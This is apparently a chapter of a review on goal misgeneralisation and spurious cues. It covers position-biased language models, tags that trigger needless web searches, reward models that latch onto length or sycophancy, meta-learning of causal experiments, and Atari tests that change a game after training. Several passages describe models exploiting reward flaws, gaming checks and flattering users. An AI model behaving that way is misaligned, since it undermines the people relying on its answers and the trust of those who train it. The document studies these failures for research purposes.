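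Language models can also keep a skill while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar turned grade-school arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions, with option A always correct in training. When they then shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the answers right, compared with 82 per cent after training on shuffled options. Many models still did the arithmetic correctly. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. On 19 per cent of the questions, its written reasoning contained the right number but it chose the wrong option. A language model acting as judge, using a looser criterion, put the figure at 66 per cent.

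The habit spread to questions unlike those in training. When a smaller Qwen model had to choose between honest work and killing people for money, it chose killing 84 per cent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question asked 50 times in each order, but the swap shows that the model chose by the position of the options rather than their content.

### Predicting which cue an agent will follow

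Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it would pursue. They trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, then retrained many of them on a second object. Afterwards they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. A single score for each object was enough to predict the more popular object in a new pair 90 per cent of the time.

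Shape generally guided these agents more than colour, whereas the agent in the line maze followed colour. Both studies used convolutional networks and PPO, so neither colour nor shape is the stronger cue in general. Influence also varied among shapes and among colours, with crosses having the most and black the least.

Brown and Young's model assigns each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training raises the values of the goal's features, faster for the more salient ones, until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and shape is twice as salient as colour. As with the lamp and the button, the advantage is squared, so an agent trained on a red cross values "cross" at 0.8 and "red" at 0.2. If training then switches to a black cross, the shape already supplies 0.8. "Black" ends up at 0.04, compared with 0.2 if the agent had started with the black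 cross. "Red" stays at 0.2.

The real agents behaved in broadly the same way. Goals from the first stage persisted, and a feature shared by both goals held back the learning of a new feature, much as in gradient starvation. The model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, and Brown and Young did only one training run per agent.

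The bias can also persist after further training without the cue. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for 200 more steps with the answer options shuffled. Some recovered on arithmetic, but in two of the three training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still chose A on about 84 per cent of general-knowledge questions.

### Training on the revealing cases

The share of training levels in which the true and the false goal must call for different behaviour varies by task, so the 2 per cent of moved coins in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured this share for three grid-world tasks. Agents needed about 10 per cent in two of them, cheese in a corner and keys and chests, and about 1 per cent in the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

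Their theory explains why a small share of distinguishing levels can fail to prevent an agent from learning the false goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the false goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible return, it may settle on that policy whenever α ≤ ε.

Their remedy chooses training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in level θ and the return of the agent's policy π:

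G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In the lamp room, a robot that follows the lamp has a regret of 0 when the lamp is above the button and 1 when the lamp is above the empty site. A program that keeps replaying the trials with the highest regret would therefore concentrate on the empty-site trials until the robot stopped following the lamp. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best average return under any mix of levels.

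When 1 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing levels, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to pursue the cheese in the corner task. The strongest method, which also made small edits to the levels and was given the highest possible return in each, worked for every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In practice, a program usually has to estimate the highest return. When the same method estimated it from the agent's own best past result, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task. The agent rarely did well on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there.

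The method amplifies rare counterexamples. When there were none to find, it succeeded only if its edits could create some. It also needs the reward to be correct in those unusual levels. The lamp room's reward would be correct there, but training contains no counterexamples because nobody ever moves the lamp.

### Tags that trigger a web search

*Spurious Tool Use* describes the experiment in which irrelevant tags came to trigger web searches. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and 500 hard math problems from the DeepMath collection, for which a Python interpreter helps. The model could use web search or Python and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, whatever tools it had used.

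In each of the main runs, the tag on the factual questions was a label resembling an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. Yang and colleagues then gave the model each test problem with and without the tag, so that any difference in searching came from the tag. The table shows the increase in the share of needless searches, in percentage points:

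| Tag on the factual questions in training | Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | +39.2 | +19.9 |
| "REFERENCE" | +20.1 | +7.7 |
| Answer-format instruction | +9.5 | +21.7 |

The same tags raised searching by at most 0.4 points in the model before training and by at most 1.8 points in a model trained without tags. The searches sometimes hurt accuracy. After training with the answer-format instruction, the model got 81.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems right with the instruction and 93.4 per cent without it. Before training, the gap was one point.

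The planted cue had almost no effect in the reverse experiment. Yang and colleagues attached code-like tags to math problems in training, then to factual questions in testing, to see whether the model would run Python needlessly. The largest increase was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 for a model trained without the tag.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only when the model has learned to use the tool well. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent over the 30 training steps, while accuracy on the mathematical ones stayed between 45 and 50. But the tags differed too, and perhaps the code tags were just poor cues. So the researchers swapped them, attaching code tags to factual questions and search tags to mathematical ones. These are the ranges across all the tests:

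| Kind of tag | On factual questions in training (needless searches later) | On mathematical problems in training (needless Python later) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Suggests code | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The tag had a large effect only when it suggested a tool the model had mastered. For example, the model that learned to search well hardly responded to code tags.

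This is weak evidence for a general rule about competence. The model learned to use only one of the two tools, but the tools also serve different kinds of questions. The experiment lacks the decisive case, a model that has learned to use Python well and is trained with code tags. If that model did not run Python needlessly, mastery would not explain the difference between the two tools. Yang and colleagues also used only one model and trained it once in each condition.

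The option-A experiment is another reason for caution. The larger Qwen models, which were better at arithmetic, mostly did not rely on the cue. But that cue let a model skip the arithmetic, while Yang and colleagues' tags prompted the model to use a skill it had just learned. Competence might protect a model from the first kind of shortcut but make the second kind possible.

The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-format instruction appeared with a factual question. Needless searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the instruction always appeared with one, by about 12 points at 90 and at 80 per cent, and not at all at 70 per cent. The sharp drop suggests a threshold, but they tested only one tag, with one training run at each level.

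To remove the habit, they changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and every unnecessary call cost 0.5:

total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

Two needless searches cancelled the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3 per cent of the mathematical problems, with or without a tag, and its accuracy did not fall. These results cover only mathematical problems, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. The judge also supplied the information that the original reward lacked about which tool calls mattered.

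*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent unwanted habits without such a judge. The training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, and later prompts omit the request. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that this reduced reliance on spurious correlations after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the technique only partly prevented reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward.

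### Planted and natural cues

Planting a cue can give clear evidence that the cue changed an agent's behaviour, because the experimenter can keep everything else in the test the same. Experimenters can also use planted cues to find out how strong a correlation must be before an agent relies on it, and whether a remedy works. These experiments cannot show how often shortcuts arise in ordinary training, because the experimenter chooses to include a false cue and sets how noticeable it is and how closely it tracks the reward. If ten of twelve planted cues produced shortcuts, that result would apply only to those twelve cues. Estimating the natural rate would take a representative sample of real training tasks and a way to find false cues that nobody had thought of.

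Experiments with planted cues could overstate or understate how much agents rely on spurious correlations in real tasks. A tag on every factual question is a more reliable cue than most that occur naturally, and the effect Yang and colleagues found disappeared at a correlation of 70 per cent. But a real task may contain hundreds of weak cues, and testers can check only the ones they think of. Agents that play Pong learned a shortcut that nobody had planted, as a later section describes.

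The origin of the correlation may matter too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds live near water, so a network that relies on the background will often be right outside its training set. A signature that happens to appear on the photographs of one kind of bird won't help the network elsewhere, and most planted cues are like the signature.

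Remedies that work on one planted cue may also fail on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on others. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem, which requires knowing roughly what the false cue might be.

### Rewards learned from preferences

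So far the reward itself has been correct. When designers cannot write down a formula for what they want, they can train a reward model on comparisons in which people say which of two behaviours is better. The reward model can then pick up a false cue before the agent has learned anything. The usual method assumes that a person prefers behaviour B to behaviour A with probability

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

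and adjusts the reward function r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They already had a correct reward formula for each task and used it to generate the preferences, so they could measure exactly what went wrong. These results are for their largest training sets, with 52,326 comparisons:

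| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, every successful recording showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. Along a line through the patient's head, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth has a difference of 10, a spoon at the mouth has 0, and a spoon 10 cm behind it has −10. The two measures are equal in front of the face, but a robot trained on the signed difference moves the spoon towards the back of the head.

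In the reaching task, the reward model gave a slight bonus for fast-moving joints. This hardly affected its accuracy on the recorded movements, but the robot learned to spin its arm faster than in any recording, at speeds where the bonus was large. An experimenter had to move the coin in CoinRun to expose the false cue, whereas in the reaching task, reward training itself led the robot to the situations where the learned reward was most wrong.

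These cues were among the measurements supplied to the reward model and had not been planted. Removing the irrelevant measurements greatly improved performance in the reaching task. Tien and colleagues also found that more data could worsen performance if some of the preferences were mistaken. One reward model with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons produced a worse robot than another with 98.5 per cent, which had learned from fewer comparisons.

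Reward models for chatbots have similar problems. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that the scores of a standard reward model were strongly correlated with the length of an answer. They were also correlated, less strongly, with its tone and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Their method adds a penalty to training,

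Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²

where Φⱼ measures one suspected shortcut, such as length. Together with a second correction for pairs of answers that differ in these features, this brought all three correlations close to zero. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 87.8 per cent, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier method and 83.6 for ordinary training of the same base model. On the hardest questions of another test the new model scored only 46.9 per cent, less than random guessing between two answers would.

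This approach works only for features that someone has listed, a limitation that *DynaCF* (2026) finds in many existing remedies. It can also suppress useful information, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and the features that Ye and colleagues extracted even included helpfulness. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) avoids listing false cues by training the reward model on edited answers, which are in effect interventions on the text. The reward should change only when an edit changes the quality of the answer. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model that separates causal from non-causal features gave nearly the same average reward to mathematical answers of every length.

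Successfully correcting one bias can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every extra word fragment. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

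Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, because training leads the model to produce answers outside that set. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of its answers.

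## Training experiments in which finding causes is rewarded

The agents in the previous section earned nearly all of their reward by following the planted cue, so they had little need to find out what caused the reward. Researchers have also built tasks in which an agent earns little unless it works out what causes what.

### Making an experiment pay

These experiments usually use meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks that differ in some hidden way, so no fixed behaviour does well on all of them. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's parameters across all the tasks. In the inner loop, the network handles a single task with its parameters fixed, and it keeps what it learns about that task only in its memory of recent observations, actions and rewards.

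Suppose the lamp room came in many versions, with the lamp and the button always on opposite sides. In half the rooms the hatch opens when the robot pushes the button, and in the other half when it pushes under the lamp. The robot gets ten trials in each room. Always pressing the button and always going to the lamp both earn an average of 5 per room. A robot that tries the button once, remembers the result and switches to the lamp if the hatch stayed shut earns an average of 9.5. The robot is still rewarded only for opening the hatch, but training now favours a policy that tests what opens it. With one trial per room the advantage would disappear, because the robot would have no chance to use what it learned.

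### Small causal graphs

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues gave their agents a new causal graph in every episode. Each graph had five variables, and one variable could raise another, lower it or have no effect on it (a weight of +1, −1 or 0). This allows 59,049 possible graphs, and the researchers set aside 408 of them for testing. One variable with no causes was always hidden, so it could act as an unobserved confounder.

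Each episode had five steps. In each of the first four, the agent could pick a visible variable and learn something about how the others related to it. In the last step, the environment forced one variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, and avoiding the forced variable earned about 0. To do better, an agent had to know which variables rose when the forced one fell.

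Correlations can mislead here. Suppose X lowers Y with a weight of −1, both have the same amount of noise, and nothing else affects them. In cases where Y happens to be −5, X averages 2.5. But if the environment forces Y to −5, X stays at its usual average of 0. The agents faced three versions of the task:

| Condition | What the agent saw in the first four steps | Result on unseen graphs |
|---|---|---|
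| Observational | Cases in which the variable it picked happened to be 5 | Beat the best possible strategy based on correlations, but only when the forced variable had a cause in the graph |
| Interventional | What followed when it set the variable to 5 | Beat the observational agent clearly when a hidden confounder affected the forced variable, and only marginally overall |
| Counterfactual | As above, but the last step asked what would have happened in the fourth step under a different intervention | Beat the interventional agent when several variables tied for the highest average |

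In the counterfactual condition, the last step reused the random noise from the fourth, so an agent could break a tie by working out that noise from what it had already seen. In all three conditions, agents that chose their own variables in the first four steps did better than agents that chose at random. An agent without memory earned only 0.08.

We would expect these gains if the agents were reasoning about causes, but the task helped them a good deal. Arrows ran only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so an agent could learn the direction of every possible arrow during training and then only had to find out which arrows were present and what sign they had. This probably helped the observational agent, since correlations alone often leave the direction open. The first four steps also offered no other way to earn a reward, so agents gave up no reward by experimenting.

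Dasgupta and colleagues found the same pattern with six variables, which allow about 14 million graphs, and a similar benefit from interventions when the effects were non-linear. *Alchemy* (2021) is a richer and much harder setting, a 3D video game whose hidden causal structure changes from episode to episode. Two powerful reinforcement-learning agents failed to learn how to work out that structure. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports more success with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which learned to predict complex dynamics that agents without a predictive model had failed to handle.

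### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent can learn to experiment by imitation if the recordings it copies show an expert experimenting. Imitation can also lead an agent to mistake an effect for a cause, as when it learns to brake because the brake light is on.

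The agent was trained only to predict the recorded actions of an expert program, without receiving any reward. In each episode, the expert faced a new graph of five variables, A to E. It intervened on every variable in turn, then used the results to make a particular variable as high as possible. In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was on the strongest causal path to E, and the agent had to carry out its own interventions. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than several simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value, or following correlations.

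The experimental phase is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy. An agent that carries it out on a new graph gets the same information the expert would have had, and then only has to use it. The recordings therefore had to contain interventions, their results and the decisions that followed, over a variety of graphs. A recording of a fully informed expert going straight to the right variable would contain no experiment to copy. The agent also had to intervene at test time, because only observing the new graph was not enough.

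The agent could adapt the routine to some extent. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the expert tested only those. The agent learned to do the same for sets of five that had never appeared together in the recordings.

A harder task used images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. In each episode only one of these features counted, and the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in that feature. For three trials the agent had a wand that could change an object's features, so it could give one object a unique shape, pick it up and see whether a reward followed. On the final trial it had no wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature. During training the agent also had to predict short explanations, for example that shape counted and that this object was the only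 square one. Agents that did not have to predict explanations learned less easily.

Explanations could even resolve a perfect confound. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always odd in colour, shape and texture at once, much as the button always had the lamp above it. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the odd shape when the odd colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects, and agents given explanations about texture chose the one with the odd texture. The agents learned which feature to follow from the explanations rather than discovering it themselves, since the recorded behaviour and rewards could not show it.

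Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a text version of the wand task, and only two of the three features ever mattered in those examples. The model could then handle episodes in which the third feature mattered, provided the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

This shows that a learner can pick up a strategy of experimenting without being rewarded for it. It does not explain where the strategy originally comes from, because the researchers had programmed an expert to experiment.

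### Rewarding an agent for breaking a causal model

Volodin and colleagues use the errors in a learned causal model to choose an agent's next experiment. In their grid world, a character loses health at every step and dies unless it eats. It can also collect keys and use them to open chests, which give the reward. A separate program uses observations of the play to fit a linear model that predicts the next value of each feature, such as health or the number of keys, from the current values.

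In one layout, the character has to take a key before it can reach the food. The character's observations sometimes show food that isn't there, so food and a key together predict a rise in health better than food alone. The program therefore learns a false link from keys to health. To expose the mistake, the character has to take the key, use it up by opening the chest, and only then eat, so that its health rises while it has no key.

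Random play and training on the ordinary reward very rarely led to the correct model in this layout. Volodin and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary reward with an "intervention reward", for which they tried three formulas:

| Method | Reward | What it encourages if the model links keys to health |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's squared prediction error | Eating without a key, because the model does not predict the rise in health |
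| Edge | Supposed cause minus supposed effect | Holding keys while health is low |
| Node | Closeness of one feature to a chosen value, with other behaviour kept similar | Having no keys, for example, but otherwise playing much as before |

PPO trains the character on the intervention reward. The program adds the new play to its data, refits the model and computes the next intervention reward. The aim is a model G whose error L is as small as possible even under the policy π that is worst for it:

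G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

The causal predictor did best in the river example by this same worst-case standard, but here the agent searches for the worst case.

With interventions, the program found the correct model more often. The Loss method did best in the layout with the key before the food, because the other two methods first have to choose the right link or feature to test. Those two stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew. In a larger layout, no run found the correct model without interventions. In a small grid with the items scattered at random, random play was enough to find the correct model.

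In the lamp room, a robot with an arm could get a Node reward for moving the lamp, which the ordinary reward never gives it. It would get a Loss reward only after it had moved the lamp by chance and the model had made a wrong prediction. But the grid-world program had help that a robot with a camera would lack, because the researchers defined its features by hand, including the combinations that let a linear model work. They also measured only whether the program found the right graph, not whether the character then played better.

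### Training language models to explore

Recent work applies the same ideas to language-model agents. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters up to three attempts at each task and let it write notes to itself between them. They also counted later attempts when rewarding an action:

G = g₁ + 0.6·g₂ + 0.36·g₃

Here g₁ is the return from the rest of the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the returns from the next two. A move that fails now but makes the second attempt succeed still earns 0.6. These are success rates compared with the strongest ordinary training method:

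| Task | First attempt: ordinary | First attempt: with later attempts counted | Within three attempts: ordinary | Within three attempts: with later attempts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and shopping, the new method lowered the model's success rate somewhat on the first attempt but raised it much more by the third. Ordinary training made the model's behaviour more uniform, so further attempts added little. The new method also had higher success rates on two kinds of household task absent from training: 81.0 per cent against 58.1, and 50.2 per cent against 36.0. These tasks require exploration, but they don't test whether a model can tell a cause from a correlate.

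Puzzles with hidden rules come closer to rewarding the discovery of causes. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which the player has to draw a path that obeys unstated rules. The model received a reward based on the outcome. Its score on new puzzles with new rules rose from 2.1 to 5.4, on a scale where matching the efficiency of human players gives about 100. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of discovery. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve.

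It is unclear how much of this gain came from better discovery. Before training, the larger model scored 8.0 on a public set of puzzles without being told the rules and only 10.1 when told them, so its main difficulty was drawing valid paths. Anthropic's much stronger Opus 5 struggled mainly to find the rules, and being told them raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, likewise found that reinforcement learning improved answers to questions about given causal graphs only in models that were already fairly competent.

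Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, directly rewarded experiments for the information they provided. A small language model proposed four interventions at a time, and training taught it to prefer the one that most improved a separate predictive model over the one that helped least. On a system of five variables, the median prediction error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of choosing experiments. PPO, trained on the same reward, did no better than the statistical method, with an error of about 2.08. The value of an experiment fell roughly 500-fold as the predictive model improved, so PPO's estimates of future reward kept going out of date, whereas the ranking of the four proposals stayed fairly stable. The system had two advantages that scientists usually lack. It knew the causal graph in advance and had to learn only how strong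 the effects were, and it could run all four proposals in simulation before choosing one.

### Why ordinary rewards seldom pay for causes

A reward for correct predictions may not favour experiments. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the frequency of a simulated crystal from records of other crystals that obeyed the same equations. With six variables and no interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92 per cent of the time, but its reconstruction of the causal graph scored 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its graph score rose to 0.80 but its accuracy fell to 80 per cent. A reward for prediction alone would therefore have favoured working without interventions, despite the worse causal graph.

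A task about experiments can still reward an agent for skipping them. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science, an agent could earn partial credit for classifying a material as a conductor without testing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) describes a correction that cuts such rewards to a quarter if the agent has taken no experimental action. But waiting counted as an experimental action, so an agent could still have avoided the penalty without running a test.

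Agents trained by reward can therefore learn to search for causes. They did so when the causal structure kept changing and their discoveries helped them earn more reward later, or when they were rewarded for the information itself. Training on a single task seldom meets either condition, because the causal structure stays the same and agents are usually rewarded only for success.

The artificial graphs also lacked much of what makes causal search difficult elsewhere. The agents received a short list of variables and could set most of them at will, and the test graphs came from the same family as the training graphs. These results don't show that such an agent could pick out the relevant variables in a new kind of environment, or that it would stop to experiment when doing so reduced its reward.

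Language models have much broader knowledge, but they also often fail to set up the right experiment. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a limited budget to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. This requires controlled experiments, which change one variable while holding the others fixed, because otherwise an indirect cause can look like a direct one. When the researchers supplied results from controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 of 15 when the other variables were free to change. In another 15 cases, it had the causal graph and only had to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled experiments. Across all the models, 94.5 per cent of the errors that the researchers could trace came from drawing conclusions before collecting enough evidence.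 Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so when given a five-step procedure, but they still did worse than stronger models.

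## Tests that alter a game after the agent has learned it

An agent that relies on a shortcut can score as well as one that has learned the game properly. To tell them apart, researchers change one element of the game after training and let the agent play again. They choose changes that make the game no harder for people, because a drop in score would mean little if the game had become harder. If the agent's score still collapses, its success must have depended on something the change disturbed. Most of these tests use old Atari games, which commercial developers designed for people to play and which contain no deliberately planted false cues.

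### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles at opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. The final score is the player's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. An agent has to bring its own paddle level with the ball, and it can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle alone.

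In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built an agent whose decisions people can read and discovered that it relied on a spurious correlation. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

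To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. The readable agent and ordinary networks trained on pixels both fell to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the objects the readable agent could use. This version played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the agent had never needed to see the opponent.

The paddle is an effect of the ball's height, as the gauge reading was an effect of the river level:

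```
                   -->  height of the opponent's paddle
ball's height
                   -->  where the agent's own paddle should go
```

The agents may have preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the Atari screen, which makes the paddle the steadier signal.

Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed the problem. In Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, where a sensible player would look. But the maps don't show how the network uses each part. A player might watch the opponent's paddle to aim past it or to guess where the ball is.

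### Editing a game's memory

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to other games. Their tool, HackAtari, offers more than 200 variants of over 30 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes values in the memory of the running game. For one Pong variant, the researchers found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is heading for the agent. The tool then applies a simple rule:

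```
if the ball's horizontal speed is positive:
    opponent's height  <-  its previous value
```

In this test, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball approaches the agent. Freezing the paddle is a cleaner test than hiding it, because every object looks the same as before and only the combination of positions is new. It should also make the game slightly easier, since the opponent no longer follows the ball while waiting for the next shot.

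Other variants stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo. Some change only colours.

The researchers tested six algorithms: DQN, three variants of it (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The agents did not learn during the tests.

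For comparison, people recruited online played 15 of the games. Each person played one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes of the original and 15 minutes of a variant. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 is probably correct.

### How people and agents scored

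The main measure is the change in score after subtracting what random play earns:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the player's average score in the original game, and R is the average score of random play. M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variant. A change of −100 per cent means the player has lost its whole advantage over random play.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars that chased them constantly, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA was the sturdiest of the six algorithms, and its average on the altered games was still above that of expert human players. Even so, it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more. These are raw scores for six of the games, before and after the change:

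| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
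| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the most striking case, stopping the cars made crossing the road trivial. People doubled their score, but DQN never got across.

The table also shows that the people were beginners. In Pong, their score improved by 55 per cent on the formula above and DQN's fell by 86 per cent, yet the two final scores were only about three points apart. In Boxing, people scored below random play in both versions, but the formula gives them an improvement of 53 per cent. They had little skill to lose, so the Boxing scores are almost no help in judging whether people keep their skill after a change of colour. Some variants also give more points. Random play scored about nine times as much in the altered version of Asterix as in the original, which probably accounts for part of people's fifteen-fold gain.

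The order of play favoured people too. Everyone played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and no control group played the original twice. People could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the variant, while the agents' parameters were fixed. The study therefore shows that people coped better with the changes than the agents did, but not whether people had learned the right rule beforehand or worked it out while playing the variant.

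### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If pixels encourage shortcuts, an agent might do better with a description of the objects on the screen. Delfosse and Blüml's team tested several kinds of agents that use such descriptions, all trained with PPO. One received a separate black-and-white picture for each type of object, showing only where those objects were. Another received a list of positions. A third was the readable agent with the decision tree.

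| Game and change | Pixels | Picture for each object type | List of positions | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stand still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |

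Changes of colour did almost no harm to the object-based agents, because the program that finds the objects gives them the same list of positions whether a paddle is green or red. The list still includes the height of the opponent's paddle, and the agent that used it lost almost every point once that paddle froze. Describing a scene as objects removes colour and background but keeps every correlation between the objects' positions. It may even make the false cue easier to use, since a single number in the list, the opponent's height, nearly always matches the height of the ball.

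The decision tree probably did well in Pong because people had chosen its inputs and, in the earlier study, had left the opponent out of them. It lost less than 30 per cent of its score on 9 of the 15 games, but its original scores were often low. It scored nothing in Kangaroo before or after the change.

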